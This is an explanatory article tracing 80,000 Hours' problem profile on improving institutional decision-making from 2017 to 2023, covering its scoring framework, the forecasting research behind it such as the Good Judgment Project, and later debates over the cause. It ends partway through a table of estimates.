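# 80,000 Hours' profile on improving institutional decision-making, 2017 to 2023

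## The profile and how 80,000 Hours compares problems

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and helps people move into them through free articles, a podcast, a job board and one-on-one advice. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to help others as much as possible. It writes mainly for English-speaking readers early in their careers. In a post on what it would and would not provide, 80,000 Hours said it served some groups less well, including people under 20, people over 35 and people who only want advice on donations.

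Much of 80,000 Hours' advice concerns which problem to work on, and it explains its reasoning in articles called problem profiles. Each profile assesses one global problem, such as pandemics or climate change, as the focus of a career. It opens with an overall verdict and a few lines each on the problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. It then gives the case for and against working on the problem and lists things a reader could do, including specific employers to consider. *Improving decision making in key institutions* is the current version of a profile Jess Whittlestone wrote, first published in September 2017 as *Improving institutional decision-making*.

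The profile is about helping governments, companies, foundations and other bodies make better judgments and decisions. Effective altruists call this improving institutional decision-making, or IIDM, and treat it as a cause area, a field that competes with others for people and money. *New problem profile* (2017), an announcement that followed in October, says that people who want to do good usually pick a problem and try to solve it better than existing institutions do. They could instead make it easier for those institutions to solve problems, including ones nobody has noticed yet. IIDM is hard to compare with malaria or nuclear war because nearly all of its value would come from progress on other problems.

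### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The method for such comparisons came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The early scores were rough and could not be multiplied into an estimate of impact. *Which cause is most effective?*, an undated early list by 80,000 Hours, scored each cause from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, where 3 meant average relative to the others. "Improving decision making" got 3 on all three.

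By the time the profile came out, 80,000 Hours had made its framework more exact. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) announced the new version on 13 February 2017. The main change was to redefine solvability, previously a qualitative score, as the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. 80,000 Hours guessed that a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow. The fullest statement of the method is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, most of which dates from 2017, with minor updates since.

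The quantity to estimate is the good that one extra person (or dollar) does. The framework splits it into three ratios, here labelled with their names:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Solvability** = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person

Expected impact is scale × solvability × neglectedness. Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, solvability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra person. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. The equation holds by definition, whatever the numbers, so a ranking can only be as good as the three estimates.

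Those estimates vary enormously. For example, 80,000 Hours says the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, a difference of more than a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much. A score is 2 × log₁₀(quantity) plus a constant. Since log(AB) = log(A) + log(B), adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

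In a hypothetical example, solving a problem would save 100 million years of healthy life each year. A hundred people work on it full time, and doubling that number would solve 1% of it. One more person would achieve roughly a hundredth of what the doubling achieves, which is a hundredth of 1% of 100 million, or 10,000 healthy years. On 80,000 Hours' scoring tables, the problem scores 12 for scale, 4 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness, a total of 24. A second problem has the same scale, but 10,000 people work on it, and doubling that number would solve 10% of it. It scores 12, 6 and 4, a total of 22. A score two points lower should mean a tenth of the impact per person. The direct calculation agrees, since 10% of 100 million divided among 10,000 additional people is 1,000 healthy years each. A newcomer should therefore prefer the first problem, even though the second is far easier to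 solve.

(The "roughly" hides an approximation. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the first newcomer achieves about 1.4 times the average over the whole doubling. The correction is practically the same for every problem of any size, so comparisons survive it.)

Scoring scale is harder than doing the arithmetic, because the assessor has to measure different kinds of good in the same units. 80,000 Hours' table gives a score of 12 to a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction, 100 million extra years of healthy life each year, or an extra $10 trillion of yearly world output. 80,000 Hours called these exchange rates extremely uncertain and admitted that it had not fully explained them. It also scored scale from a longtermist view, which holds that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority, so in practice the scores depended on effects on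 future generations. Ideally, scale also includes spillovers from one problem to another. These account for almost all of the scale of institutional decision-making, but they can't be read from a table.

The 2017 version measures neglectedness by counting only direct effort, meaning work by people who intend to solve the problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which few people research directly but which much biomedical research helps to address. Such indirect work is supposed to be reflected in the solvability score, since it will already have used up many of the promising approaches. Management consultants and academic psychologists similarly contribute indirectly to institutional decision-making. Leaving them out makes the field look nearly empty, so the assessor must remember to lower the estimate of what doubling the small remaining effort could achieve. Solvability is usually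 the hardest factor to score anyway, because it is a forecast. Where progress depends on new techniques, 80,000 Hours relied on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

A problem's score also depends on how broadly it is defined. Narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually good part of global health to work on. 80,000 Hours warned that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse just by redefining it. This matters a good deal for a cause as broad as improving decisions in important institutions, where a few promising techniques might score very well while the whole does not, or the other way round.

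### From scores to judgement

Taken at face value, the scores showed very large differences between problems. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, the organisation's assumptions in 2016 implied that working on risks from artificial intelligence was over a thousand times more promising than working on health in the developing world. That equals a gap of more than six points on the 2017 scale.

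80,000 Hours later stopped ranking problems this way. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained in a forum discussion in December 2023 that the back-of-the-envelope estimates behind the scores had not been driving the organisation's views, and that the numbers gave a false impression of precision. She gave no date for the change, but it was probably gradual. The profile on institutional decision-making still had numerical estimates in late 2022 and had lost most of them by March 2023.

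Judgement replaced the scores, with Koehler in charge. She surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, and discussion inside the organisation was constant. As the "point person", she decided how to combine all this into a list, without a vote. She started from the previous list and updated it, which gave lasting weight to earlier research and to the views of longer-standing figures such as Benjamin Todd and Rob Wiblin. She conceded that her own opinions would probably have an outsized influence, though she aimed for a list the whole organisation could stand behind. The formal role was new that year, and there were two research staff. The organisation kept the three factors as a way of thinking, and Koehler said that they still substantially drove its views. 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* describes the same arrangement today, with no formula for combining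 the advice.

Koehler was answering a forum user, Vasco Grilo. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems*, Grilo (2023) argued that the rankings probably shape many careers, citing a 2022 survey of about 3,480 effective altruists in which 58% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. He asked exactly how the list was produced, including whose ratings counted and by how much. He pointed out that forecasters normally combine opinions by a formal rule, and encouraged 80,000 Hours to try one and see whether the result differed. He granted that he knew of no research comparing formal with informal methods when there are only a few forecasts to combine. He also noted that the old framework amounted to a weighted-factor model, a sum of scores with fixed weights, and suggested building another from the factors that actually drove the organisation's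 views.

Koehler was unsure whether this should be a priority, because the organisation had many ways to improve its advice and others might be more valuable. She thought it might be worth doing with more research capacity, but guessed that a new model would still give a misleading sense of precision.

That is a fair answer to the weighted-factor model but a weaker one to the simpler proposal. 80,000 Hours was already collecting personal rankings, and it could have published their median or spread without estimating anyone's impact precisely. Readers would then have seen how far the point person had moved the list. Publishing these figures would also have been more consistent with the profile on decision-making, which recommends research into better ways of aggregating expert judgement. In the organisation's defence, it could not have checked its aggregation rules against outcomes, as forecasters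 can, because nobody will ever observe the true ranking of the world's problems.

Formally aggregating advisers' views would not remove errors they share. Grilo noted that the six advisers named on the website were all quite connected to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers whom the site did not list. But 80,000 Hours accepts that most of its advisers share its basic worldview, and that it would probably struggle to find out if that worldview were badly wrong.

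### Dates and surviving copies

80,000 Hours first published the profile on 25 September 2017 and made a major update on 25 March 2023. Both dates appear in a podcast listing for a machine-narrated edition, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* (2017). The organisation also edited the page before and after the 2023 update, so an account of its versions has to rely on copies and statements from the time.

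The October 2017 announcement reproduces the original profile's opening, which is about the American decision to invade Iraq. A bibliographic record of Whittlestone (2017), *Improving institutional decision-making*, preserves the author, the title and a one-sentence abstract. Moss, Clayton and Green, writing for a working group on the cause, later quoted the profile's judgment that improving institutional decision-making was "among the most pressing problems to work on".

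The late 2022 text survives in a Spanish translation, *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*. The translation links to archived web pages saved on 16 and 17 October 2022, so the English text behind it can't be older than that, and its structure and estimates place it before the March rewrite. It isn't a reliable substitute for the 2017 original, because some of the wording had changed, although much of the opening is identical. For example, the death toll given for the Iraq war rose from "thousands of lives" in 2017 to hundreds of thousands in the translation.

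An English working copy of the rewrite exists, still full of web formatting codes, under its title at the time, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making (especially in important institutions)*. Unlike the live page, it has no passage on voting reform, and it includes a footnote disclosing that an 80,000 Hours trustee sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI. Some of these changes may have been made just before publication and others long after. The narrated edition seems to follow a later text, since it has the newer title and the same number of footnotes as the live page. It is therefore a better source for the dates than for the wording of March 2023.

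Koehler also announced the rewrite in a short forum post that lists what she thought was wrong with the previous version and what she did about it. One change was to cut the opening, and the working copy no longer begins with Iraq.

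## The 2017 profile and the forecasting research behind it

Whittlestone began with the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The intelligence community had told policymakers it was "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which the policymakers took to mean near certainty. 80,000 Hours noted in its announcement of the profile that the phrase could as easily have meant 80% or 70%. The people involved never really worked through the probabilities, or what would follow if the estimate was wrong.

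She also gave a less innocent explanation. Some critics think the US had already decided to invade, and that this decision drove its intelligence gathering. That would be an extreme case of motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. A number might have helped if the trouble was a vague phrase, but if the government had made up its mind, a careful estimate of 80% might have changed nothing, and reformers would have had to work on incentives instead. Whittlestone allowed for both explanations, but the research she drew on is mostly about making better estimates.

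Whittlestone's reasons for ranking the cause so highly went beyond Iraq. She wrote that our institutions look much like the ones that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they must prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. In lines that Moss and colleagues quote from the 2017 text, she called the risks "rapidly growing" and said better decisions in important institutions could help with "almost all other problems".

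80,000 Hours also argued that the field was neglected. The fullest surviving account of this argument is in *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*, the Spanish translation from late 2022. 80,000 Hours wrote that plenty of consultants and academics try to improve decisions, but very few test techniques rigorously or get the best-tested ones into the most influential institutions. The US government spends about $800 billion on education, which also makes society better at solving problems, but little public or charitable money goes explicitly to how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours also considered whether people had neglected the work for good reason. Innovation might be extremely hard, institutions might resist it, and large controlled trials are slow and expensive.

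Ian David Moss offered some informal evidence of the gap in a comment on his group's post. He wrote that over two decades inside dozens of mission-driven organisations, he had seen job roles and training for strategy, operations and evaluation, but hardly any for making decisions.

### Scoring forecasts

Iraq is a vivid example of the problem, but one bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad process. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner discuss the case in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. They warn, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), that people replace the hard question of whether the judgement was reasonable with the easy one of whether it was correct. An event given an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. No one can rerun history to find out what a different policy would have done, either. In 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate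 forecasting matters*, Tetlock gives the example of Ronald Reagan's defence spending, on which people can hold opposite views indefinitely.

Tetlock's answer was to collect many forecasts and score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, so the outcome was 0:

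- A forecast of 100% scores (1.00 − 0)² = 1.00, the worst possible.
- A forecast of 80% scores (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64.
- A forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose an analyst believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. An analyst who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.20 if they claim certainty.

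(Tetlock and Gardner add up the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score. On their scale a 50% guess scores 0.5, where the version above gives 0.25. Percentage comparisons come out the same either way.)

The score rewards both calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, and resolution, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Good forecasters need both. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 research review for Open Philanthropy, *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, gives the example of someone who answers "true, with 50% confidence" to a list of statements of which half are true. That person is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help you tell which statements are true.

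Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Tetlock and Gardner, whom Muehlhauser quotes, point out that anyone can get a score close to 0 by predicting hot, sunny June days in Phoenix. A fair comparison requires many people to answer the same questions over the same period.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up such a comparison in 2011. It had already run classified prediction markets, in which intelligence staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. The early success of those markets led IARPA to try a public contest, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, an article on what sport could learn from the contest. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such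 as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a given date.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), an article that shares the book's title, reports that the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions by 2015. The detailed analyses use smaller groups. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) covers 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge, so the results may not apply to an ordinary office.

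The project also ran randomised experiments, which varied whether volunteers got training and whether they worked alone or in teams that shared information and argued. The training took an hour at most and taught people to start from how often similar events have happened, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they exist and watch for common biases. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The researchers later merged the two courses. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Chang and colleagues, covers all four years, and Muehlhauser quotes the results.

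| Year | Training | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic reasoning | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with added politics module | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | Similar to year 3 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

A 10% improvement would turn a score of 0.30 into 0.27. That gain is modest, but the training takes only an hour. The gains did not grow when the researchers expanded the course. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reports a similar advantage, about 10%, for teams over people working alone.

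Selecting the best forecasters mattered more. Each year the researchers took the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that for two years in a row they did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if their first results had been luck. A later review, Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, says superforecasters scored 30 to 40% better than forecasters as a whole. Prediction markets within the project beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15 to 30%. Tetlock and Gardner grant that the markets might have done better with real money and more traders.

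The project then combined the individual forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often. It also pushed the result towards 0 or 100%, because each forecaster has only part of the available information and would be more confident with all of it. By the project's own account, its best forecasts were 35 to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%. This last result made the research famous. It compares a carefully engineered combination of forecasts with a market, so it doesn't mean that a typical amateur knows more than a typical analyst.

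How much of this came from training and teams is open to dispute. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credited training, teaming and the tracking of top performers. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a re-analysis in the same journal, estimated forecasters' underlying ability with a different statistical model and questioned that interpretation. The researchers also chose superforecasters on merit and then gave them able teammates, so the superforecasters' later success reflects a mix of talent, teamwork and motivation.

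A Norwegian replication suggests that superforecasters' accuracy comes from talent. Norway's defence research establishment began a tournament in 2017 that collected 465,673 predictions from 1,375 people on 240 questions. Paal reports that its best forecasters, who had no training and no elite teams, outperformed others by almost exactly as much as the American superforecasters had with their first forecasts. The questions also had longer time horizons, averaging 521 days, about four times as long as in the American tournament. An institution could still use this finding, but it would have to search for good forecasters, which is harder than giving everyone an hour's course.

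### Calibration training, scenarios and expert panels

The case drew on calibration training as well as forecasting tournaments. EA Global's (2017) summary of a talk Whittlestone gave in London that year mentions calibration training and explicit forecasts as practices that might bring substantial improvements. By late 2022 the profile cited Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy that had trained over 1,000 people. The consultancy reported that after five exercises 80% of them were well calibrated, 10% had improved but were not yet well calibrated, and 10% had not improved.

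Those exercises mostly use trivia questions, and it is not obvious that the skill carries over to real decisions. Douglas Hubbard, the firm's founder, thinks it does. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at an IT research firm, who then assigned probabilities to 20 events in their industry. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated, while 16 untrained clients were very overconfident. But Hubbard did not assign the training at random, so the analysts may have differed from the clients to begin with. The oil company Shell had a more practical success with its geologists, who before training gave 40% confidence to sites that yielded oil less than 20% of the time. Shell trained them on old cases with known results, and afterwards about three in ten of their 30% predictions came true.

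Shell's geologists practised on the kind of judgement they made at work, which fits Tetlock's advice in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. He thought the benefits of practice transferred only modestly from one subject to another, and suggested practising on questions close to the ones you care about. Megan Kelly and co-authors later tested a commercial course on 70 intelligence analysts and found that calibration improved overall on a mix of interval estimates and two-way choices. Intelligence analysts are closer to the right people to test, but the questions were still quite different from the decisions their work informs.

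The other methods had less evidence supporting them. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for reducing bias in intelligence analysis, such as listing and checking key assumptions. In the late 2022 text, 80,000 Hours says that they seem to draw on sound psychology but that researchers have tested few of them against a control group. The scenario training that Chang and colleagues tested is a partial exception, because they designed it to resemble what intelligence analysts already learn, and it worked about as well as training in probability.

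In the Delphi method, members of a group give estimates and reasons anonymously, see everyone's answers and then estimate again, usually for a few rounds. Anonymity should make it easier for them to change their minds. Paal describes mixed results, with some large effects, and notes that the method's supporters blame the failures on poor implementation. They may be right, but that explanation makes the method hard to test.

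80,000 Hours used scenario analysis as a cautionary example. Thousands of articles had discussed how imagining a wider range of futures might correct overconfidence, but nobody published an experiment on whether this made predictions more accurate until 2005. That experiment found that it did not. The warning is a good one, though accuracy may be the wrong test. The psychologist George Wright said that planners use scenarios to challenge assumptions and prepare for several futures, and that scenarios are not designed to produce predictions that can be scored (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Phadnis (2017) found that experts preferred more flexible investments after practising scenario planning. So a method can change decisions without improving forecasts, though the changed decisions may not be better.

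### The work 80,000 Hours recommended

The late 2022 text divides the possible work into four kinds. The first is testing promising techniques more rigorously, ideally against each other and on real judgements. The second is basic research into new techniques. One open question there is how to recognise good reasoning when there will never be an objective answer to score it against. IARPA and Tetlock both had projects on this.

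The third is to get the best-tested methods adopted where they matter most. 80,000 Hours suggested jobs in national security, technology policy, defence and international development, at large foundations, and at consultancies such as Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. Someone might take one of these jobs to learn what obstacles the institution faces, without expecting to change anything soon. The fourth is to direct more funding to the other three, for example as a programme manager at IARPA. Small donors had few good options for doing this.

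Whittlestone used part of her 2017 talk to raise uncertainties about doing this kind of work. In late 2022 the main worry was getting institutions to adopt new methods. These require training and effort now, while their benefits are abstract or distant, and bureaucracies often don't reward accuracy. Real-money prediction markets might also count as illegal gambling. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that overcoming such barriers mattered more than inventing better techniques. It advised readers who were confident that one problem was much more urgent than the rest to work on that problem directly. It also granted that bad reasoning may not be the main obstacle, since people may simply lack information about which problems matter.

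### Whether institutions use forecasts

A better forecast does good only if it changes someone's decision. An official might be willing to go to war only if the chance of hidden weapons were above 90%. Learning that "highly probable" means 80% would reverse that official's decision to go to war. It would make no difference to an official whose threshold is 50%, and the number hardly matters to one who wants war anyway. A tournament can show that forecasts have improved without showing how often the improvement would change a decision.

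Institutions do seem to need help with their judgement. ScienceBlog describes research by Friedman in which national security officials were more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. But institutions have been slow to adopt the techniques that would help. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that organisations in most industries somewhat rarely put serious effort into the accuracy of their judgements, even though specialists knew the techniques well. Paal says US intelligence did not adopt the methods that won its own tournament. The work of running a tournament is a poor reason not to adopt them, since the Norwegian one took less than half of one researcher's annual work. However, the Good Judgment Project did not measure how much time the forecasters themselves spent.

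Microsoft, Google and Goldman Sachs tried internal prediction markets. Many such markets made forecasts more accurate, but most of the organisations that tried them stopped using them. Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland reviewed the literature and, Paal reports, advised most companies against running them. If managers mainly lacked accurate forecasts, more of these markets should have survived.

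Britain has shown more interest. Its government set up a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020, and Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 forecasters. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes a much smaller trial, in which 17 trainee public health specialists in England were invited to forecast events in the COVID-19 pandemic up to three months ahead. Officials will evidently make forecasts when asked, but participation figures and Brier scores can't show whether their ministers or managers then made different decisions.

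Part of the difficulty is what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can score a question only if it is concrete and resolves soon, and the typical tournament question resolved within about 100 days. Many of the biggest decisions depend on broader judgements about many years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts looking more than five years ahead did about as well as random guessing. The Norwegian results, at 521 days, narrow this gap somewhat, but that is still a short horizon for a government planning its defences. Forecasting is also only one of six parts of a decision that Moss and colleagues list. The others include framing the choice, setting goals and finding options, and even a perfect forecast would do little to improve those three.

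There is still a reasonable case for continuing this work. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, finds strong evidence that some tools work and calls much of the remaining literature immature. It also argues that even small gains in accuracy could matter a great deal, because a single national security decision can have enormous consequences. That argument justifies experiments inside institutions to measure the effect on decisions. It gives weaker support to the confidence of the 2017 profile, and 80,000 Hours later conceded that it did not know much about how far better forecasting improves decisions in practice, especially in large institutions.

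## Disagreement over the cause and the revised text, 2018 to 2022

In a 2020 post on what it would and would not provide, 80,000 Hours still named improving institutional decision-making as one of seven priority problems. The other six were AI, biorisk, global priorities research (how to divide limited resources between causes), building effective altruism, nuclear security and extreme climate risks. 80,000 Hours did not sort the seven into tiers. When a reader argued in the comments for advice that was impartial between causes, 80,000 Hours replied that without a ranking it would lose one of the most informative parts of its advice.

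By 2022, 80,000 Hours had two tiers of priority problems. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry on improving institutional decision-making, last edited on 14 July 2022, 80,000 Hours rated the cause a "second-highest priority area", slightly below four others. The EA Forum's *Nuclear security* gives that problem the same rating, while its *Global priorities research* puts that field in the top tier. 80,000 Hours also labelled its own profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, as highest priority.

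The date of the split is less certain. A bibliography lists EA Forum's *Nuclear security* (2022) under 30 March of that year, so the two tiers probably existed by then, and they may be older. In December 2020 Moss and colleagues wrote that the cause was still among 80,000 Hours' priority areas, and that a broad category that included it, building capacity to explore and solve problems, was one of the organisation's top two priorities for career paths. Because that ranking was of career paths, it doesn't show whether the problems were already in tiers. The first four problems in the 2020 post could also be the later top four, with nuclear security and institutional decision-making next. The split may therefore have made an existing preference explicit, without any change of mind about this cause.

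### What the cause included

Ian David Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced their working group in that December 2020 post. Interest had been growing, and a Facebook group that Moss started in 2018 had nearly 900 members. But no organisation coordinated the work, and Moss and his colleagues thought people couldn't direct donations or careers with confidence because they knew too little about what worked. Other effective altruists had also told them that the cause seemed fuzzy or too broad.

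Part of the problem was that Whittlestone had not said which "key institutions" she meant. The group proposed defining them as centrally managed bodies that directly control disproportionate funds, or set rules, incentives and norms that affect many people. It left open whether parliaments should count. It defined the cause as increasing both the technical quality and the "EA alignment" of the most important decisions these institutions make.

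In 2021 the group, which later renamed itself the Effective Institutions Project, surveyed 74 effective altruists on the scope of the cause. The median respondent put five of nine proposed fields fully in scope. The governance, leadership and culture of whole institutions ranked first, at 77%. Of the 43 people who commented on the definition, a large majority objected to its mention of effective altruism. They mostly worried that outsiders would distrust reformers who wanted to align institutions with their own ideology. Several thought reformers should work towards the institution's own goals.

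One commenter on the announcement pointed out that asking how to improve decisions, and then applying the answer to institutions, might lead to quite different conclusions than asking how to improve institutions. Moss replied that the emphasis on decisions was much of what had drawn him to Whittlestone's profile.

In a post on problems beyond its current priorities, 80,000 Hours listed voting reform and global governance separately from institutional decision-making, though it thought better voting methods could improve institutional decisions. It also listed improving individual reasoning separately, and guessed that this would usually do less for global problems than a more institutional approach.

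That guess is hard to reconcile with a complaint some readers had about the profile. One forum user thought it described the problem well, as a matter of how institutions drive our lives, but offered almost nothing except narrow aids to individual judgement such as calibration training. Another wanted new institutions whose rules would give people selfish reasons to act for the general good. The complaint is mostly right about the remedies, though "individual" is a little unfair, because prediction markets and the Delphi method combine the views of many people. Even in late 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that changing an organisation's incentives might help, but recommended no particular way of doing it.

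### Better decisions at harmful institutions

An institution with bad aims may do more harm if it gets better at making decisions. Lizka Vaintrob took up this problem in summer 2021, as an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She had been trying to work out how much good prediction markets do, and got confused about what the cause was for. Her paper, *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021), separates value-neutral work, which produces better tools for any institution whatever its aims, from value-oriented work, which tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

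Vaintrob's rough model multiplies how well an institution's aims match the general good by the quality of its decisions and other factors, such as its power. The match can be negative. Suppose a new forecasting tool raises decision quality from 2 to 3 at two institutions, one with a match of 1 and the other with a match of −1. The first now does 3 units of good instead of 2, and the second does 3 units of harm instead of 2, so the tool produces no net benefit even though it improved decisions at both.

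Vaintrob guessed that institutions are slightly beneficial on average, but she worried that a few might be overwhelmingly harmful and gave factory farming as an example. She concluded that anyone promoting a general-purpose tool should explain why it would help good institutions more than bad ones.

One commenter thought the danger was smaller than this, because most institutions have benign aims and the harm they do is a side effect that better decisions should reduce. The commenter added that a company can't keep making money unless humanity survives. This is a decent argument about catastrophes, which would ruin the company too, but it is much weaker where the harm falls on someone else. A meat company can prosper while its animals suffer, and better decisions may just help it sell more meat.

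Moss instead replied that professional networks are so isolated from each other that a tool anyone could use may in practice spread mainly among well-intentioned groups. He believed this was happening with the forecasting site Metaculus. Vaintrob called this a really good point. Still, the large companies that tried internal prediction markets were evidently willing to experiment with such tools.

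Moss also disputed Vaintrob's classification of the profile as value-neutral, arguing that Whittlestone wanted to help influential institutions and those working on important problems. Vaintrob agreed that the profile was implicitly selective, but it was selective mostly about influence. By late 2022, 80,000 Hours was recommending work at organisations that control a lot of resources *or* work on important problems, and an organisation can meet the first condition whatever its aims.

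### Choosing which institutions to improve

The working group had already started taking a more selective approach. In August 2021, three weeks before Vaintrob posted her paper on the EA Forum, it published a framework for choosing among institutions. The Effective Institutions Project said outcomes could be improved by bringing an institution's goals closer to the interests of everyone it affects, or by helping a well-intentioned institution achieve its goals.

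To compare many institutions at once, an assessor using the framework first estimates how much depends on each one's decisions, both in a typical year and in an extreme one, such as a year with a nuclear war. The assessor then estimates how far a large but realistic effort could improve those decisions, and subtracts what other reformers would achieve anyway. The result is a rough upper limit on the benefit. A second version, for judging a specific plan, also includes the plan's costs and risks. One risk, similar to Vaintrob's worry, is that a more capable institution will serve its own constituents at everyone else's expense.

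The project applied the first version in a landscape analysis in March 2022. It began with a list of 1,207 institutions, checked which ones often had members on global commissions, and asked 92 experts to nominate the most powerful, of whom 30 replied. It then drew up a shortlist of 77, wrote profiles of 41, and used a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a well-designed investment of $100 million in each might achieve. The model covered wellbeing over the next 10 years and existential risk, the risk of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers, over the next 100.

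The main finding was that the opportunities were concentrated. About 70% of the total benefit came from the top ten institutions on either measure, and seven institutions made both top tens:

- Amazon
- DeepMind
- Meta
- OpenAI
- the Executive Office of the US President
- the US National Security Council
- the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party

The project estimated the chance of an existential disaster over the century at about 8%, and thought that improving all 41 institutions might lower it by up to 1.2 percentage points.

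The project stressed that these numbers are very uncertain. The analysis took 250 to 300 hours. More than half of the profiles rested on desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution, and none had been reviewed by several outside experts. The project took its risk estimates from a database in which AI was rated far more dangerous than anything else, so organisations involved in AI were bound to dominate the 100-year ranking. The agreement between the two rankings is also less impressive than it looks, because both gave weight to extreme scenarios.

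One reader said he could not update his views based on calculations he couldn't see. Moss at first offered to share the spreadsheet on request, then decided to let everyone see it. Another reader thought the importance of these institutions was obvious and asked what anyone would do to influence Amazon or the president. The project had made much less progress on that question than on which institutions to work on. It had a few speculative ideas, such as a group in the US Congress devoted to future generations, but it advised people to learn more about the top institutions before trying to change them.

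### The text of late 2022

80,000 Hours revised its profile during these years, but the revision did not settle the dispute. The version translated into Spanish as *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional* had "epistemics" in its title, a word effective altruists use for how well people form beliefs and weigh evidence. The introduction, which in 2017 had been about making it easier for institutions to solve problems, now also covered making it easier for them to understand the world. 80,000 Hours also said that the key was to work out which institutions, decisions and aspects of decision-making mattered most.

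The profile still opened with Iraq, and its leading examples of what worked were still forecasting, calibration training and prediction markets. The reading list was broader, with interviews on voting reform and on Taiwan's experiments with democracy, and a link to Vaintrob's paper. But the arguments against working on the problem did not include the worry about harmful institutions.

80,000 Hours recommended working on the problem but considered it less urgent than its top areas, other things being equal. It thought the work was especially promising for good researchers, people well placed inside influential institutions, and anyone unsure which specific problem mattered most. It described the depth of its investigation as shallow.

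Even so, 80,000 Hours estimated that making important institutional decisions nearly optimal, within the limits of human ability, would raise the expected value of the future by perhaps 0.1% to 1%, and that doubling the effort would go about 1% of the way toward that goal. Between 100 and 1,000 people were already doing the most relevant kinds of work full time, depending on how one counted them.

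The framework multiplies scale, solvability and neglectedness to get the good done by one more person. An extra worker adds 1/1,000 to a field of 1,000 people and 1/100 to a field of 100, so the extremes are:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from near-optimal decisions, as a share of the future's expected value | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the effort | 1% | 1% |
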